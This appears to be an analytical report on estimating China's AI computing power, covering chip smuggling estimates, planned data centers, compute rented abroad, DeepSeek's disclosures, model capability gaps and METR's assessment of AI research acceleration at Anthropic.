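Nvidia has commercial reasons to play down smuggling, so Huang's admission is good evidence that it happens. His failure to find diversion in Malaysia is much weaker evidence that none occurred, since Megaspeed had hidden some of its chips from Nvidia. Huang wrote in his prepared *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that no company could stop smuggling alone, and he mentioned Fleet Intelligence, new Nvidia software meant to help detect it. If smugglers cannot switch the software off, it could provide better figures than any of the sources above.

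Sellers in China are fairly easy to find, because Chinese law does not prohibit selling these chips. In 2024, a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have them and spoke to 11. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the American think tank CNAS, counted 132 listings on three online marketplaces. Listings that gave a stock figure averaged about 1,200 processors for servers and 400 for separate cards. The listings implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist considered the data unreliable. Several sellers may have been advertising the same chips, or chips they hoped to get once a customer paid.

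### From known cases to a total

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modeled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy large quantities directly from server makers and send some of them to China. At the central estimate, smuggled chips would account for about 10 percent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year.

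Epoch AI made two separate estimates and then combined them. One counts sellers, largely following the CNAS paper. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, while users arrange the rest themselves. In a simplified version, with values from the middle of each range (75 sellers and 1,560 chips), the result is:

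75 × 1,560 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

The other estimate starts from the public allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then divides the result by the share of smuggling that it thinks investigators and journalists have found. For example, if 150,000 of the alleged H100e arrived and that was a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 600,000. The total would be 1.5 million if the share was 10 percent, and about 190,000 if it was 80 percent.

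These illustrative totals are close to Epoch AI's result, a median of 530,000 H100e with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, for which there is hardly any direct evidence. Epoch AI's central assumption of 25 percent draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smugglers are as likely to be caught.

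Combining the two methods gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute. The table compares this estimate with two others, using Epoch AI's conversions and 90 percent intervals.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 H100e (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 H100e (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 H100e (194,000–1.3 million) |
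| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 H100e (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 H100e (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used the CNAS assumptions about sellers. Epoch AI's combined interval also looks too narrow. Its lower end is higher than that of either method it combines, partly because averaging two sets of random draws narrows the range.

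Grunewald forecast that smuggling would bring China only as much compute in 2026 as about 20,000 Nvidia B300s provide. That is about 50,000 H100e, or a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. Grunewald expected H200s, which Nvidia could now sell to China under license, to provide about 60 percent of the compute China acquired in 2026. Legal supply on that scale should give buyers less reason to pay smugglers.

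The forecast's 90 percent interval runs from 2,000 to 100,000, a fiftyfold range. Ranges this wide are hard to avoid when an estimate multiplies several poorly known quantities, as the CNAS model did with the number of front companies, the size of their orders and the share they divert. If three independent quantities are each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, the top of the range for their product is about 45 times the bottom.

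A few very large schemes also account for much of the total. The alleged Super Micro scheme involved about 56,000 B300-equivalents, nearly three times Grunewald's central forecast for all smuggling in 2026. An estimate of smuggling could therefore depend more on whether one operation of that size is still running than on hundreds of small sellers. Smuggling responds quickly to policy. In April 2025, the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to sell legally to China, and demand for smuggled chips rose.

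### Planned data centers in Xinjiang

Official documents can also make a country's supply look larger than it is. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* reported on investment approvals, tenders and company filings for about three dozen data centers in China's western deserts, where companies aimed to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. About 80,500 were for Yiwu County in Xinjiang, according to 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, and the rest were for 38 smaller projects in Xinjiang and Qinghai.

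These documents were unusually specific about the chips, and Bloomberg confirmed that a construction site existed at Yiwu. But they recorded only what the companies wanted to buy. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that American officials doubted China could obtain so many restricted chips. Nvidia argued that smuggled products were a poor basis for a large data center, though it had an interest in making smuggling look impractical.

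The smuggling estimates support the officials' doubts. The approvals date from late 2024, and 115,000 chips would have been more than four-fifths of the CNAS estimate for all chips smuggled into China that year. Other Chinese buyers also wanted these chips, including developers with far more money than a new operator. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is 466,000 chips, so the plan could have been possible by the end of 2025, but it would have needed about a quarter of the supply.

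In one of the larger projects, the company Nyocor planned to install 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s, but its first phase had only 250 servers and 2,000 chips. An analyst who entered the full plan in a database would have overstated the project's computing power by a factor of 2.5, even if Nyocor had completed the first phase. News reports can lead to the same error. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* says in its text that the chips are scheduled for installation and may be unobtainable, but its headline presents them as already acquired.

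Satellite images of cooling equipment could help estimate how many chips the Yiwu site could run. At the roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip of xAI's Colossus 1, the 80,500 chips at Yiwu would need about 120 megawatts of IT power. If images showed cooling for only 20 megawatts, the site could run at most about 13,000 such chips. Cooling for 120 megawatts would show that the operators had built for all 80,500, but the racks could still be empty or hold Huawei chips.

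The tenders are still useful evidence of demand. Companies that named restricted chips in public documents probably did not expect trouble with the Chinese authorities, and some may have had a supplier in mind. Others may have listed an ambitious number of chips to win land, electricity or investment.

### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies can use Nvidia chips without bringing them into China. Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company to use 15,000 B200 chips. That is about 37,500 H100e, almost half as much as Huawei's campus at Horinger. American law allowed these arrangements when Carnegie described them in May 2026.

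According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, an Indonesian company bought 32 racks with about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips from Aivres, a California server builder that buys chips from Nvidia. INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai, uses them remotely from China. Trade records and satellite images would show a data center in Jakarta with an Indonesian owner, and only contracts, people or network traffic could connect it to Shanghai.

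Analysts who count chips by location or owner will therefore underestimate how much compute Chinese developers can use, possibly by a lot. Grunewald cites a SemiAnalysis projection that ByteDance's largest cluster with the American company Oracle, in Southeast Asia, might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That would be about 625,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China owns less than 5 percent as much compute as America does. If Chinese companies rented 3 percent of American compute, they would have at least 60 percent more than they own.

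ChinaTalk estimates China's compute at about 2.8 million H100e, including rented chips. A second ChinaTalk analysis started from what Chinese companies and users need and reached nearly the same figure. The two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished, so their agreement is better confirmation than the agreement among the smuggling estimates, although the second analysis involved a lot of guesswork. It also suggests that China's official total, about 2.2 million H100e in June 2026, omits some of the compute its developers can use.

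Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States, but the Carnegie Endowment thinks they probably prefer other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. A government that wants to know who rents a foreign data center needs help from the host country, the operator or its own spies. Until recently, it could not learn much from export licenses either. The US Commerce Department could have included conditions on remote access in its licenses for exported chips, but had not done so by May 2026.

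Since November 19, 2026, a rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. EconoTimes reports that on November 16 the Commerce Department also announced a license requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies with their headquarters in the United States are exempt.

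The licensing process may be as useful to American intelligence as the restriction. Operators that apply will have to address who uses their chips, so officials will have records that did not exist before. Those records will cover honest applicants best. A Chinese developer could still rent through a subsidiary or reseller that conceals its identity, and the Super Micro case suggests that some companies would lie to inspectors.

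The exception for American buyers could also leave a gap. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Whether the exception covers such companies depends largely on whether the Commerce Department treats them as American. If the rules cut Chinese developers off from rented chips, where chips are located will become a better guide to those developers' computing capacity, but the developers will have more reason to buy from smugglers.

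## DeepSeek's papers, staff and leaked plans

Outsiders learn what a developer does with its chips mostly from what it and its staff write and say. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, surprised much of the world in January 2025. It is a good test case because it has described its main models in detailed papers and lets anyone download the models' parameters, the numbers set during training.

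### What DeepSeek had published before January 2025

In May 2024 DeepSeek published a paper on V2, a model with 236 billion parameters. V2 is a "mixture of experts", a model made up of many smaller networks. It uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word), so it calculates with only 21 billion parameters at a time. DeepSeek reported that V2 had cost 42.5 percent less to train than its previous large model, and that it had compressed the data the model keeps in memory while writing an answer by 93.3 percent. An analyst could have concluded that the company was getting more out of each chip.

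The V3 paper of December 2024 was more specific. DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. Outsiders can check whether this is plausible, because training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

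6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip

That is a third of the chip's peak speed at 16 bits and a sixth at 8 bits. Huawei has reported about 30 percent of peak for a well-tuned run on its own chips, so DeepSeek's figures are believable. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth as many chip-hours, the chips would have had to run faster than their peak speed. Failed runs, or other chips that DeepSeek didn't mention, wouldn't show up in this arithmetic, though.

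At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the whole run needed about 3 megawatts of IT power, as little as the small centrifuge plant that American analysts considered difficult to detect. A state watching only buildings and power lines would have missed V3.

Investors mostly reacted a month later, when DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, or about $600 billion, as Zegart and Johnston (2025) note in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*.

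Much of the alarm concerned a training cost of about $6 million. DeepSeek had calculated this figure by assuming that each chip used to train V3 rented for $2 an hour, and had explained that it covered only the final run. The figure excluded earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases. According to Zegart and Johnston, experts put the true computing costs closer to half a billion dollars. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, 24 times as many as it used to train V3.

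The low and high figures can both be right, because the low one is the cost of a single training run and the high one covers all the computing hardware available to the company. A government that took $6 million as the cost of the whole program would badly underestimate what a rival needs to get that far. The hardware figure is also much harder to check, because DeepSeek had published nothing from which an outsider could calculate it.

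### Tracing the authors

Zegart and Johnston used the same papers to study DeepSeek's staff. They took the 223 names on its first five papers and looked them up in OpenAlex, an open catalog that links researchers to their publications, citations and institutions. They could analyze 211 people and found affiliations for 201. Of those, 111 (55 percent) had only Chinese affiliations on record. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now train such researchers at home, and that chip export controls do nothing about this.

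The author lists also give a rough idea of how fast DeepSeek's research staff grew. Its first paper, in January 2024, listed 86 authors, and the V3 paper that December listed 197. But by then DeepSeek had begun to credit data annotators and business staff as authors. Without them, the V3 paper lists about 150 researchers and engineers, so the research team less than doubled.

OpenAlex's career data can be wrong because it is difficult to tell which papers under a common Chinese name belong to the same person. The catalog places 15 of the DeepSeek authors at American institutions in 2025, including a children's hospital in Boston. At least two of the people whom Zegart and Johnston describe as having stayed in the United States after training there are on all five DeepSeek papers. It is more likely that their records are mixed up with those of namesakes than that they worked on every major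 DeepSeek model from America. The record for Wenfeng Liang, the founder's name, shows repeated moves between the United States and China, which may be the same kind of mistake.

Such errors make the staff look more foreign-trained than it is. But OpenAlex can also miss study or work abroad that led to no publications there, so the true share who never left China could be higher or lower than 55 percent. The method covers only people DeepSeek chose to name.

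Two later papers, on V3.2 in December 2025 and V4 in April 2026, brought the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. The slight fall in this share means little, because the proportion of authors without known affiliations rose from 10 to 24 percent, and many of these may be young researchers who have never left China. About 70 percent of the authors with international careers ended up in China. Thirty-one people are on all seven papers, the same 31 who were on all of the first five. This suggests that DeepSeek has kept its core team, though a company can credit people who have already left.

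In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the company's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding their passports. Such limits make it harder for foreign governments to meet researchers at conferences and for foreign companies to hire them. They also suggest that someone in authority thinks these employees know something valuable, but they don't show what that is.

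### What missing papers can reveal

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, drew the best-known inference from missing papers. In early 1942 he visited a university library in Voronezh to see whether foreign scientists had responded to his research on uranium fission. He found that American journals no longer carried papers on fission or any work by the leading researchers. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to withhold such papers. Soviet spies had already warned Moscow about British bomb research before Flyorov wrote his letter.

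A research group's silence is strong evidence of a secret project only if groups without one rarely stop publishing. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a group has a secret project, and expects such a project to stop the group's papers 90 percent of the time. Silence raises that chance to 67 percent if only 5 percent of groups without a secret project stop publishing, but to just 11 percent if 80 percent of them do.

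Flyorov's case was close to the first of these. Fission was the most exciting subject in physics, scientists competed to publish on it, and many of them at different universities stopped at the same time. The war could also explain part of the silence, since many physicists had moved to radar. AI companies are closer to the second. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, partly because of competition.

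DeepSeek has published so consistently that a sudden stop would be more informative than silence from OpenAI. The evidence would be stronger if its core authors also stopped appearing at conferences while other Chinese companies kept publishing. But DeepSeek raised money from institutional investors for the first time in July 2026, and they may want it to publish less.

### V4 and the leaked transcript

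More often, a company discloses some details and withholds others. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, it announced that it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training. But Huawei did not specify which stage of training its chips had been used for, as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) point out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. In pre-training, the most expensive stage, a model learns from trillions of tokens. Post-training then improves the model, largely by having it generate answers and scoring them, so much of that work resembles inference.

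During the July fundraising, Liang answered investors' questions for about four hours, and a transcript leaked online. In it, he reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's current Blackwell chips. Bloomberg then reported that DeepSeek had paused a further funding round and that the leak had frustrated Liang, which suggests that at least some of the transcript is genuine.

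The ratio of four to one is roughly consistent with the chips' computing power. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, the older Ascend 910C as 0.76 and the newer Ascend 950 as about 0.5, so one Blackwell equals about 3.3 910Cs or 5 950s. The whole allocation would be about 10,000 H100e, an eighth of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger campus. Liang had an interest in impressing investors, but this is a modest claim.

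Tech Buzz China and Cunningham reached a similar ratio for inference, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. For training, they estimate that Nvidia's newest chip does the work of eight to ten Ascends. They also calculated from DeepSeek's estimated revenue and its prices that paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. By their estimate, the 16,000 chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion a day if they mostly ran Flash, the smaller version of V4, or 3 to 5 trillion with the larger V4 Pro. Huawei's chips could therefore plausibly handle most of DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training, but this doesn't establish that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them.

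Whether it could have done so is a separate question, but the Chinese delivery company Meituan has provided some evidence. Meituan reported in 2026 that it had trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. It did not name the chips but disclosed that each had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 series and suggests that Meituan used the older 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or a similar chip.

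Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated from the number of active parameters and tokens that LongCat took about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as V3. They calculated that 50,000 910Bs could have done this in about 33 days. Huawei had made an estimated 300,000 910Bs by the end of 2025. Meituan did not disclose how long the run took or how often chips failed, so outsiders can't tell how efficient it was. Its account still makes it credible that a Chinese company can pre-train a large model without Nvidia chips, though DeepSeek seems to reserve Nvidia chips for its most important training.

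### The plan for 160,000 chips at Ulanqab

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at the data center it is building in Inner Mongolia. That is ten times the allocation in the leaked transcript. Each chip is equivalent to about half an H100, so 160,000 would provide about 80,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has now.

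Supply is the easiest part to check. 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026), a Chinese technology news item, puts the year's 950DT output at only some hundreds of thousands of chips and says Huawei may need more than a year to fill the order. Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 for 2026 is consistent with this, and DeepSeek would need half of that number. Huawei also has other customers, so an analyst can be fairly confident that the cluster will not be complete before late 2027.

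The power figures are also consistent. At the power per H100e that Epoch AI forecasts for Huawei's next building at Horinger, 80,000 H100e would need about 300 megawatts of IT power, or about 400 with cooling and other overheads. That is less than half of the gigawatt planned for the site, and TechNode also reports that these chips would be only part of its eventual capacity.

Satellites could show whether anyone is building. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* puts the start of partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, so the building shells and cooling equipment should appear well before then. But DeepSeek has not acknowledged the project, and the operator VNET has a large site of its own in Ulanqab. An analyst would need documents or a human source to tell whose buildings they were. The Next Web also mentions reports that DeepSeek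 is developing its own inference chip with SMIC, and if it succeeds, some of the racks may never hold Huawei chips.

Outsiders cannot check what DeepSeek intends to do with the chips. Bloomberg's sources said the company wanted them for inference and had no plans to train on them, although Huawei designed the 950DT with training in mind. If the sources are right, the cluster will affect how many users DeepSeek can serve more than how good its next model is.

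### How far Chinese models trail American ones

A government can download a Chinese open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and test it on its own computers without the developer's knowledge. Such testing can be fast. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out one week after the Chinese developer Moonshot announced the model.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks in hacking, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It combined the results with a method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

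chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

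DeepSeek's own tests implied a gap of only two months. V4 Pro did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on public tests that the best models have nearly mastered, including one mathematics competition where it scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI belongs to the US government, which might like to see a large gap, but it committed to its set of tests before it knew the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

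Other estimates from 2026 suggest a much smaller gap between US and Chinese AI. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", and 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) describes an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence that found the smallest gap yet. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) measured Kimi K3 on two indexes and got very different results.

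| Source | Chinese model | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Today, from Stanford | Best in March 2026 | Model performance | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | CAISI's own set | About 8 months |
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's data | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | DeepSeek's selection | About 2 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July | Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 months |
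| 观察者网, from Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September | LiveBench | 3 percent |

The percentages are the least useful because they compare scores, which bunch together near the top of a test. The same calculation puts V4 Pro 3 percent behind GPT-5.5 in the mathematics competition and 44 percent behind on CAISI's unpublished programming test. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was 15 percent early in the year, so Chinese models have clearly improved on LiveBench, but nobody can convert a 3 percent gap into months without knowing how fast the leaders' scores are rising.

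The two results for Kimi K3 differ mainly because the indexes score models differently. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short programming problems and tasks for AI agents, in which Chinese developers are strong. Epoch AI's index accounts for each test's difficulty, much as CAISI's method does. It is the better guide to general ability, although its score for Kimi K3 was preliminary. On that index, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI also reports a four-month gap since January 2026, but that gap is between open-weight and closed models from any country.

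All these gaps measure how long ago an American model was as good as the Chinese one is now. A government may care more about how long China will take to match today's best American model. scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, about 9 to 11 months after its release, roughly twice the gap measured for Kimi K3. This forecast extrapolates from trend lines, so it could be wrong.

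The source of China's AI ability also matters. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through smuggling, espionage and distillation. If the second part is large, China would fall further behind once American companies stopped releasing models or blocked distillation. Test scores don't show how large each part is, and scaling01 thinks that distillation explains some of the progress but that nobody knows how much.

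Nor can tests measure models that a company has not released. To estimate the gap between finished models, an analyst would have to correct for the time each side keeps them back:

gap between finished models = gap between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

If the measured gap is five months, and American developers hold a model back for three months before release while Chinese developers do so for one month, the real gap is seven months. If a Chinese developer were secretly holding back a strong model for longer than the Americans do, the real gap would be less than five months. Outsiders rarely know either delay. They do know the minimum for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's staff had a version of it by February 24, six weeks before the announcement.

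## Research progress inside American labs in 2026

American developers use their strongest models for their own research before releasing them, and never release some. A rival that tracked only data centers and product launches in 2026 would therefore have missed part of the developers' progress. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let an outside evaluator study its internal data.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

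METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models itself.

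The main public measurement of this progress uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score for each model. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Unreleased models have no launch date, so METR dated each one from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

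Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR also used confidential evidence to reach its overall judgment of "about twice", and it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

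METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave the figure little weight. A researcher who can now write an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may lead nowhere.

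To avoid helping other developers speed up, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. A rival could read METR's conclusion in the news the day METR published it (e.g. AP, 2026), but could not check it or learn how Anthropic had achieved the result.

### What the public evidence showed

Published test scores already suggested that Anthropic was speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at about 1.7, and that recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. But an observer with only the released models' scores could also have concluded that Anthropic made one large jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of unreleased models made that explanation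 much less plausible. A rival needs to know which is true, because a faster pace would widen its gap with Anthropic every month, not just once.

Well-informed outsiders had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast one of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to see than the acceleration. After METR published, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores had also begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have gained from the same training technique a year later, in which case its models' help with research would explain much less of the acceleration. METR also thinks that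 factors other than AI were important in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Outsiders cannot determine how much AI contributed without the redacted evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers another explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a simple model of research:

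progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labor and the company doubles its research compute to match, progress doubles. The extra labor alone would multiply progress by only 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46, so AI would account for slightly less than half of the gain. The added compute would help a rival track this progress, because extra chips leave physical traces, but the rival could not tell from those traces whether the chips were running experiments.

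Revenue is another public indicator, but it is easy to misread. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined growth rate would rise as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company grew any faster than before.

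### What the companies said

Anthropic publicly disclosed less than it knew. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, it was less certain. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate was just below two and that it called exceeding two "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 for one of the company's main indicators, using figures in the private report. The public statement was defensible, but a foreign analyst could have concluded from it that the acceleration was well short of two.

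Earlier public reports were also a weak basis for an estimate. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because a staff survey had problems with its size and wording. METR also noted that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence.

Securities filings are probably more reliable, because misleading investors can bring legal penalties. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment,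 concluded from public documents that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and the lab attributed the above-trend score of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organizational investment. But DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

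Both statements could be true. AI might do much of the work while the overall pace stays the same, if progress is also becoming harder, or it might have started to speed up progress after the period the October report covers. But the two statements had different audiences. The October figures come from a safety report, where a finding of rapid acceleration would raise questions about risk. Kavukcuoglu was speaking to the Financial Times about the lab's improved position among its competitors (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*).

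The data in the October report are more useful than either summary, though they measure how much the lab uses AI, not how fast it advances. The News International reports that AI writes over 75 percent of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. An analyst who saw only the 91 percent figure might have expected a large acceleration, but about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

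Chinese readers had all the public claims almost immediately. 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026) reported Kavukcuoglu's statement the same day. In September, cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) repeated an unconfirmed report that Google was close to a breakthrough in recursive self-improvement. It also described suspicions that American companies were calling for a slowdown to keep out competitors. An analyst in Beijing who shared those suspicions might have dismissed Anthropic's warnings, which METR's data later supported.

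### Algorithmic efficiency

Analysts can put a number on the kind of algorithmic gains that made DeepSeek a surprise. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of k each year. After t years, a data center with C H100e can do what would have taken this much compute at the start:

C × kᵗ

If k is 3, a site with 100,000 H100e will be able to do in two years what would originally have taken 100,000 × 3² = 900,000 H100e. Its output per unit of electricity can rise even if its chips, cooling and electricity use stay the same, whereas an unchanged diffusion plant has a fixed ratio of output to electricity.

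Estimates of k vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes k about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), guessed about 4 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Scher (2025) got a far higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by measuring how little compute later models need to match earlier ones.

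| Estimate | k per year | What 100,000 H100e is worth after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, low end | 1.8 | 330,000 H100e |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 | 800,000 H100e |
| Amodei | 4 | 1.6 million H100e |
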